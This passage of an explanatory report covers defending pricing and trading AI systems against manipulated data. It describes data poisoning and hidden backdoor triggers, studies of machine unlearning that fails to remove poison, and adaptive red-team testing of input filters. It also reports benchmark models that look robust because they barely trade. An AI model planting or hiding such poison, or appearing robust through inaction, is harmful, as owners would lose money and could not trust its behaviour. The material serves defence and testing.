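According to ChannelX, RepricerExpress gave Amazon details of every affected seller and transaction. Engadget's *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny* (2014) reports that Amazon said it had cancelled the "vast majority" of the purchases. Sellers who shipped their own goods could cancel without a penalty. For sellers who stored goods with Amazon, cancellation depended on how fast Amazon dispatched them. Fortune reports that Amazon could not cancel dispatched orders, though it did cancel some with slower delivery. One games retailer told Channel 4 News that goods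 worth £10,990.78 had already left (*Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch*, 2014). Another seller claimed to have lost stock worth £100,000 within two hours, according to EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch*, but early claims like this may include orders that Amazon later cancelled.

Stopping orders before dispatch can reduce the loss from a wrong price. *URGENT*, an unverified post on Amazon's seller forum, describes a £599 product listed at £10 for one minute, during which buyers ordered 30 units. The seller feared losing more than £17,700, but only 18 orders had shipped, for a loss of £10,602 on those orders. A shop can give itself more time by waiting an hour before dispatching any order priced far below normal.

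A completed blockchain transfer normally cannot be reversed. Zeng and colleagues describe two safeguards that developers can build in beforehand: a pause that stops further transfers, and an emergency upgrade that replaces faulty code. Neither returns money that has already been transferred. After the 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund run by software, recovering the money required changing the rules of the whole Ethereum blockchain, and few victims could expect enough support for such a change.

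Zeng and colleagues also recommend a delay of 24 to 48 hours before sensitive changes take effect, so that users can withdraw their money if someone hijacks an administrator's account. The same delay would hold up a legitimate price correction, as at Moonwell, so administrators should still be able to pause new loans immediately.

### When correcting the input isn't enough

If a false listing has lowered the hotel's price, removing the listing restores the price at the next hourly update, because the model never changed. But if false bookings have taught the model to charge $170 instead of $150, blocking the rival's accounts does not correct tonight's price.

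The hotel can tell the two problems apart by running the current model on inputs from an ordinary day before the attack. If the model sets the price at $150, the recent inputs were at fault. If it still sets the price at $170, the hotel should run an older model on the same inputs. If the older model sets the price at $150, then something in the newer training records changed the result, and that could be poisoned data or a real change in demand.

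### Restoring an older model or retraining

Restoring an older model takes minutes if the owner has kept one from before the first false record. Suppose the false bookings began in March, the hotel retrains at the end of each month, and staff notice the problem in June. The models from March, April and May are all suspect, so the hotel needs the one from February. If it keeps only the last three models, it has no clean copy.

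The older model also lacks everything learned since. If real demand has changed so that the best price is now $160, a model that charges $150 costs the hotel about $50 a night. That loss may be acceptable for a week while staff clean the records, but not for a year.

Retraining on cleaned data keeps the newer information, but how well it works depends on how much of the poisoned data the owner finds. For the hotel's demand curve, finding most of it is enough. With five false bookings on each expensive night, the model sets a price of $230 and the hotel loses $3,200 a night. If staff remove four of the five, the retrained model sets a price of about $159 and the hotel loses only $40 a night.

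A hidden trigger is much harder to remove. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, put a small white pattern on some training images and labelled them all as one category, so that the model would misclassify any image with the pattern. When 1% of the training data was manipulated, retraining without 80% of the false images did not remove the effect. As with the trigger phrase in language models, no genuine data contradicted the false examples that remained. An owner who suspects a trigger should therefore be wary of retraining on partly cleaned data.

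### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain records, without retraining it from scratch. A hotel whose demand model can be retrained in minutes does not need it. It matters more for language models, which can be very expensive to retrain.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned records and could use up to 10% of the computing power of the original training. In one test, 2.5% of the 50,000 training images were poisoned to reduce an image classifier's overall accuracy.

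| Repair | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Reverse the training on the poisoned images | 10.0%, no better than guessing |
| Retrain only the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Continue training only the last layers on clean images | 63.8% |
| Train a copy to imitate the model except on the poisoned images | 84.2% |
| Continue training the whole model on clean images | 86.7% |
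| Retrain from scratch without the poisoned images | 89.2% |

Continuing to train on clean images recovered 87% of the lost accuracy, but it usually failed against targeted poison, which makes a model misjudge only the cases an attacker has chosen. None of the eight methods worked against every kind of poison.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poison moves a model further than ordinary records do, so undoing it takes more computation. It also moves the model in a direction that clean data barely affects. For a hotel, thousands of genuine weekday bookings might do little to correct a poisoned price for New Year's Eve.

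Later results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack, even when the owner had identified all the poison. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reversed the training on about 1,000 poisoned samples in a model that summarises text. This took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor and hardly affected the quality of the summaries, though good summaries alone don't prove that the poison has gone. The same approach had reduced the image classifier to guessing, but here the researchers used very small steps and went back to an earlier version of the model if quality fell by more than 5%.

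Some methods work when the owner has found only part of the poison. Goel and colleagues found that one of them, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the white-pattern trigger when only 10% of the false images had been identified. But it failed completely when the attacker had instead swapped the labels of two categories, and it reduced the model's general accuracy. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) introduced a version that cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

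An owner who bought a model from a supplier may not have the training data. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of new samples with the same kind of corruption to estimate how the corruption changed the model, then subtracts that change. This nearly eliminated hidden triggers with little loss of quality. However, the owner has to know what kind of corruption to imitate, which is hard after an attack that nobody fully understands.

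Attackers can also target the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poisoned data designed to make unlearning take more time and computing power, so the model's owner should set a time limit after which staff stop unlearning and retrain the model.

Any repaired model needs a test on the cases the attacker targeted. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that most methods appeared to work under a standard test of whether a model retained information from the deleted records, but a more sensitive test found traces of the poison. The hotel should check the repaired model's prices for expensive nights separately, because a good average over the year could hide bad prices on the ten nights that matter.

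### Whether AI shortens correction time

The best recent evidence on AI monitoring comes from studies of computer failures and security alerts, not of manipulated prices or trades. Each study covers only part of the time it takes to correct a problem.

At Meta, the time between detecting and mitigating an incident was about 52% shorter when staff investigated with the AI agent Diviner than in comparable incidents without it. Ghosh and colleagues, who work for Meta, did not assign incidents at random, so the teams or problems may also have differed. Diviner took a median of seven minutes to produce a first useful explanation and identified the exact cause in 45% of scored cases, and people still decided what to do.

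The same improvement would not save the underpriced shop any money. A 52% cut to the ten minutes its staff need after detection would reduce the correction time from 30 minutes to about 25, but the stock runs out after 15.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a randomised trial of 167 security analysts, although Microsoft was testing its own product. Analysts with the AI agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, or 3.1 times as many under less favourable assumptions. Most of the gain came from the agent putting suspicious emails first and removing the others from the queue. Analysts with the agent spent 53% more time on each malicious email, but their average time per email did not change significantly. A similar tool for a pricing system could put the alarms most likely to be true first, but a person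 might never see those it wrongly cleared.

Other studies tested AI for checking alarms. *ContextBuddy* (2025) reports that an assistant reduced checking time by 24% and increased accuracy by 21.1% in a user study that included non-experts. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI investigator recognised 97.1% of real attacks but rejected only 73.4% of false alarms, within the 70% to 80% range the paper gives for experienced human analysts. If it did equally well on the retailer's 1,009 daily alarms, it would keep nearly all nine true ones and about 266 false ones. Staff would spend 23 hours a day checking alarms instead of 84. Only about 3% of the remaining alarms would be true, far below the 39% that would justify a halt.

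Staff who see the AI's verdict may also stop looking for its mistakes. Bono planted malicious emails that the agent had supposedly judged safe. Analysts who saw that verdict missed 46% of them, while analysts working without AI missed 17%. An owner can reduce this risk by giving staff a random sample of the alarms the AI has dismissed, with its verdict hidden.

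## Testing the defences and assigning responsibility for losses

Bono could measure how often analysts missed malicious emails because he had planted them himself. An owner can test any other defence the same way, by attacking the system and counting how many attacks get through. The result depends heavily on how much the attackers know.

### Testers who know the defence

A tester who knows nothing about a defence mainly finds out whether it stops old attacks. Lee and Park's input cleaner passed such a test, but anyone who had read its code could have got a false comment past it. Real attackers learn how defences work from published code, former employees or trial and error. The owner should therefore give testers the code and thresholds, and let them change tactics after each failure.

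Testers should score a defence by the strongest attack they find. If nine attacks never work and a tenth always does, the average success rate is 10%, but an attacker who discovers the tenth will succeed every time.

A few failed attacks are weak evidence that a defence works. If an attack fails 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. It takes about 300 failures in a row to show that the rate is below 1%. The trials also have to differ, because sending the same report 300 times to a model that always gives the same answer counts as only one trial.

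### Attack success at a fixed false-alarm rate

The share of false reports a filter blocks means little without its false-alarm rate, the share of true reports it blocks, because a filter that blocks all news stops every false report. Suppose two filters give each report a suspicion score and block those that score above a threshold.

| Filter | False reports blocked | Genuine reports blocked |
|---|---|---|
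| A, at its supplier's setting | 95% | 20% |
| B, at its supplier's setting | 80% | 2% |
| A, adjusted to match B's false alarms | 60% | 2% |

Filter A looks better in its supplier's brochure, but at the same false-alarm rate it lets through twice as many false reports as Filter B. The owner can choose the false-alarm rate based on how much time staff have to check blocked reports. If the hotel receives 50 genuine reports a day and an employee has time to check one blocked report, the rate can be 2%. Testers should start adapting their attacks only after the owner has fixed the threshold. Otherwise, the owner may loosen it to block more reports and stop the attacks in the test.

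### Measuring the money as well

Suppose one defence lets ten of 100 attacks change a decision, at an average cost of $50, and another lets through only two, at $5,000 each. The second stops more attacks but loses $10,000, while the first loses $500. A test report should therefore give the average loss and the largest one.

The owner can measure the loss by running an attacked copy of the system alongside a clean one. *TradeTrap* (2025) gave every trading agent $5,000, replayed the same month of prices for about 100 US stocks, and changed only the attacked component. Any difference in the final balance comes from the attack or from random variation in the model's answers. Running the clean copy several times shows how large that variation is.

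Tests need to measure the attacker's profit separately from the victim's losses. *Adversarial trading* (2021) simulated a market in which an attacker reduced the profit of a market maker, a trader who constantly offers to buy and sell. But the attacker lost about 50,000 on average in the simulation's units, while the 40 ordinary investors each lost about 2,000 less than before. Someone looking for profit would have no reason to attempt this attack, but a rival who wanted to hurt the market maker might still accept the loss.

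The defence also costs money on days without an attack. If delaying genuine news costs a trading agent $30 a day, the owner pays about $11,000 a year, which is too much to prevent one $5,000 loss a year.

### When an agent looks robust because it does nothing

An agent that never trades will pass any test that counts how often manipulated data changes its decisions. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *TraderBench*, when they tested 12 language models on cryptocurrency trading. Each model traded on four versions of historical prices: the original, one with random noise, one with altered trends and false breakouts, and one with false signals aimed at common trading rules. The score, out of 100, combined the return, the return relative to its volatility, the share of winning trades and the largest fall in value.

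| Model | Original prices | Random noise | Altered trends | False signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 32.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 46.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Gemma3-27B | 62.7 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 55.2 |

Seven of the 12 models, including Grok, scored between about 32 and 34 on every version. Yuan and colleagues infer that these models probably traded very little or bought once and held. Grok came second overall in the benchmark, which also covers financial research and options, so a high overall score doesn't show that a model responds to the market.

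Gemma lost 28 points when the researchers added random noise, the largest drop in the study, which makes it the least robust model by that measure. Its worst score was still slightly above Grok's best, so an owner who chose Grok for its stability would have had lower scores in every test. Gemini is a better example of robustness, because it scored well above the inactive group on the original prices and hardly changed under attack.

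The crypto section had only six tasks, and each model ran once, so the exact ranking could be luck. Even so, an owner should run a simple test before attacking an agent, by counting its trades on clean data and comparing its profit with that of an account that makes no trades.

### Timing a full shutdown

A shutdown drill begins with a false reading that the staff on duty don't expect. It runs either on a copy of the system or on the live system with limits so low that any loss is trivial. Timing starts at the first wrong decision. It ends for the hotel when the last travel site shows the safe price, and for a trading agent when the broker confirms that no orders remain open. In the RepricerExpress failure, wrong prices already sent to Amazon took hours longer to correct than the tool's own prices, so a drill that stopped timing when the tool showed the right prices would have missed most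 of the delay.

Staff should cut off the agent's access at the broker or the payment company instead of sending it a stop command, since it may be following false data or not responding at all. They should also repeat the drill with the usual decision-maker unavailable. If staff need 20 minutes to notice a wrong price and ten to withdraw it, but wait three hours for a manager to answer the phone, letting the night clerk stop the software will save far more time than a better detector.

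### An acceptance checklist

The hotel can work out its thresholds from the losses it can bear. Suppose it can afford to lose $3,000 from one attack across all dates. Its price floor of $116 limits the loss to $34 a room, and it sells about five rooms an hour even at low prices. An attack then costs at most $170 an hour, or $2,040 over 12 hours, so the hotel can leave an overnight problem until morning.

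| What the hotel tests | Threshold it chooses |
|---|---|
| Revenue with the defences on and no attack | At least 98% of revenue without them |
| Genuine event reports blocked | At most 2% |
| Success rate of the strongest attack, at that false-alarm rate | At most 5% |
| Largest loss in any trial, across all dates | $3,000 |
| Prices beyond the hard limits that reach a booking site | None in 1,000 attempts |
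| Correction time in an unannounced drill on a Sunday night | 12 hours |
| Time to restore a clean model that reproduces an approved price | One day |

Supporting the 5% threshold at 95% confidence requires the strongest attack to fail in 59 varied trials in a row. The owner should write down the thresholds before the test and count the whole test as failed if any one of them is not met. The hotel should repeat the tests whenever a supplier updates the model or the data source changes.

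### Which rules already apply

No market regulator sets numbers like these for a hotel, but trading firms and some lenders have legal duties as well.

In the United States, the SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) has applied since 2011 to brokers that can send orders to an exchange or similar trading venue. Before sending an order, the broker must check it against preset credit or capital limits and reject it if its price or size looks wrong. The duty is the same whether a person, a fixed program or a language model produced the order.

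Since January 2018, the European Union's securities law MiFID II and a technical standard called RTS 6 have required investment firms that trade by algorithm to test their algorithms, cap the price, value and volume of orders, generate real-time alerts within five seconds, and be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. If an investment firm runs a language model that decides when and how much to trade, that counts as algorithmic trading. A private customer who connects an agent to a broker usually isn't an investment firm and so doesn't have these duties.

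Both sets of rules restrict orders but not the evidence behind them, so an agent's order to sell 100 shares can pass every check even if the agent is reacting to a fabricated report of an arrest.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be suitably accurate and to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must address attacks such as data poisoning and manipulated inputs. The article sets no maximum success rate for these attacks, so developers must choose and justify one. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess individuals' creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance, but not those that trade shares or set hotel prices.

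| System | US and EU trading controls | AI Act's high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that trades shares | Yes, for the US broker or EU investment firm | No |
| AI that scores an individual's credit | No | Yes |
| AI that prices life or health insurance for individuals | No | Yes |
| AI that scores a company's credit | No | Generally no |
| Retail or hotel pricing software | No | Generally no |
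| Blockchain lender that follows fixed rules | Generally no | No, because rules written entirely by people are not AI under the Act |

The AI Act's duties for credit and insurance were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, Article 15 isn't binding on lenders, but they can use it as a guide.

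### What regulators have proposed

Most official statements about AI agents in 2026 were warnings, questions or proposals, and created no new duties.

On 10 June the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, published 12 draft practices for using AI. Four cover a firm's overall governance, six cover the stages of developing and using AI, and two cover cyber and supplier risks. The FSB (2026) says the practices are not meant to be an international standard, and it planned to publish a final version in October. The law firm Linklaters points out that they could still have practical force, because supervisors may come to use them to judge whether firms are meeting existing duties.

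In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that financial rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person can't realistically approve everything an agent does. She raised the possibility of kill switches that would stop trading across a whole market, and left open who should pay for an agent's mistaken or fraudulent payments. She said only that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed", though The News International's *Bank of England warns AI poses growing threat to financial stability* describes the speech as the first signal that AI needs its own regulation.

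In its July report, the Bank concentrated on cyberattacks. It also confirmed an upcoming consultation on how firms manage cyber and technology risks, according to the banking association UK Finance (2026). A consultation invites comments on possible rules but does not impose them.

By 26 November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) had cited recent incidents as evidence that AI agents are hard to control, both individually and in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) explains that the committee behind the report still considered agents' use in the most important financial functions limited, but wanted safeguards to increase with the agents' authority. The committee also listed accountability, liability and compensation as unresolved.

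In the United States, seven members of Congress led by Foster and Sherman (2026) sent the SEC 13 questions on 23 June and requested answers by 31 July. They asked whether a broker keeps all its duties when a customer uses an outside agent, whether the SEC requires limits on money or order size, and whether it has assessed the risk from manipulated information and prompt injection. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public reply by 13 August. The letter doesn't change brokers' duties.

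### Do autonomous agents need their own rules?

In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) argues against a new regulatory regime. He places AI in a line of tools from the telegraph to electronic trading, and says that firms remain responsible for the results of whatever they deploy. A rule written for today's models would also become outdated. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), whose members would have to pay for compliance, likewise asked the FSB to keep its approach technology-neutral, adding that not adopting AI can also create risks.

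The case for this view is good where a regulated firm runs the agent. If a bank's agent orders ten times too many shares, the bank is responsible, and a size limit blocks the order whatever produced it. A special rule for language models might even encourage the bank to avoid the rule by using an older program.

The argument is weaker when customers bring their own agents. The broker may not supervise the agent, its developer may not be a regulated financial firm, and the customer usually can't audit the model. Atkins made his case before Robinhood opened its stock accounts to such agents on 27 May. His principle that firms answer for the tools they deploy doesn't establish which firm has deployed an agent that the customer brought.

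Limits on each account also don't rule out a crash caused by many small accounts. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, 400 agents crashed the market with only 300 shares each, and the exchange's trading pause never started. A market-wide kill switch might work better, but somebody would have to decide who may use it and what happens to investors who can't sell.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has taken a middle position. Its chief executive told Parliament in October that it was not asking for new powers over AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that six days later the FCA announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, authority and accountability. The FCA also said its existing rules on reporting major incidents would extend to serious AI failures and near-misses.

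New rules would affect few regulated firms immediately. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of respondents had deployed agents, but only 2%, or about two of the 105 firms in the detailed results, had given any of them broad autonomy. Even counting planned systems, fewer than 10% expected agents to make high-impact decisions such as executing trades or starting payments, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The survey leaves out private investors, who may need rules sooner because brokers already allow them to let an agent trade for them.

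### Recovering money from the manipulator

Manipulators ought to pay for the losses they cause, but the Mango Markets case shows that they may not be held responsible. In 2022 Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of MNGO, the token of the blockchain trading and lending platform Mango, and took $110 million from the platform by borrowing against the inflated value. A US jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, but a judge overturned all three verdicts in May 2025.

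The judge acquitted him of wire fraud because the evidence did not show that he had made false statements to Mango (Bloomberg Law, *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case*, 2025). The judge vacated the other two convictions because New York was the wrong place to try him (Bathgate, Stansfield and Sohail, *Mango Markets Guilty Conviction Overturned on Appeal*, 2025). That second ruling did not clear him of manipulation, and the government could consider new charges.

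Eisenberg argued that his actions were lawful because Mango's code allowed them. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the court did not accept that this settled whether he could lawfully move MNGO's price on other platforms. In the latest reported step, prosecutors appealed the acquittal, saying the judge "ignored critical evidence", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*.

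A lender might strengthen a later fraud case by requiring each borrower to confirm that they have not manipulated the collateral's price, because a borrower who had done so would then have made a false statement. But a conviction does not by itself return the money, and an attacker nobody can identify will not repay it.

### Suppliers, operators and customers

A data supplier pays only what its contract and the law require, which may be far less than the loss. Suppose a false price costs a trading firm $10,000, and the supplier's contract limits its liability to one year's fees, or $1,200. Even if the supplier was at fault, the firm bears $8,800 of the loss. If the supplier correctly reported a price that someone else had manipulated, it may owe nothing. Lewis Silkin lists liability among the terms that financial firms increasingly negotiate in AI contracts. Firms should check whether their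 contracts cover manipulated data as well as outages.

The operator usually bears the loss first. The hotel has to honour valid bookings or compensate guests, then try to recover the money from the supplier or the attacker, for which it needs records. Business Quarter says financial firms will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Those three facts are a good minimum for any operator's records.

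Private investors may be both operator and customer. WSB-TV's *Is agentic trading safe?* summarises what several brokers told customers about trading agents in mid-2026.

| Broker | Control or condition |
|---|---|
| Robinhood | Uses a dedicated account, sends a notification for each trade and lets the customer disconnect the agent; the customer assumes all risk for its trades |
| Public | Requires the customer's approval before an agent starts |
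| Coinbase | Lets the customer set limits on trade size and spending |
| SoFi | Runs rules that the customer sets and can test on past data |
| Kraken | Says it keeps a person involved |

Robinhood also says it does not control, supervise or audit the agents. Its terms do not settle every dispute, because US securities law voids contract terms that waive compliance with it. For example, a broker must apply the Market Access Rule whatever the customer has agreed to. But if an agent makes a small, correctly executed trade because of a false news story, the customer will probably bear the loss.

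A notification after each trade won't prevent that loss, but it may help the customer stop the next one. The dedicated account protects the customer better if the agent can't borrow or draw on other accounts. A customer who can bear to lose at most $500 should then put no more than that in it.
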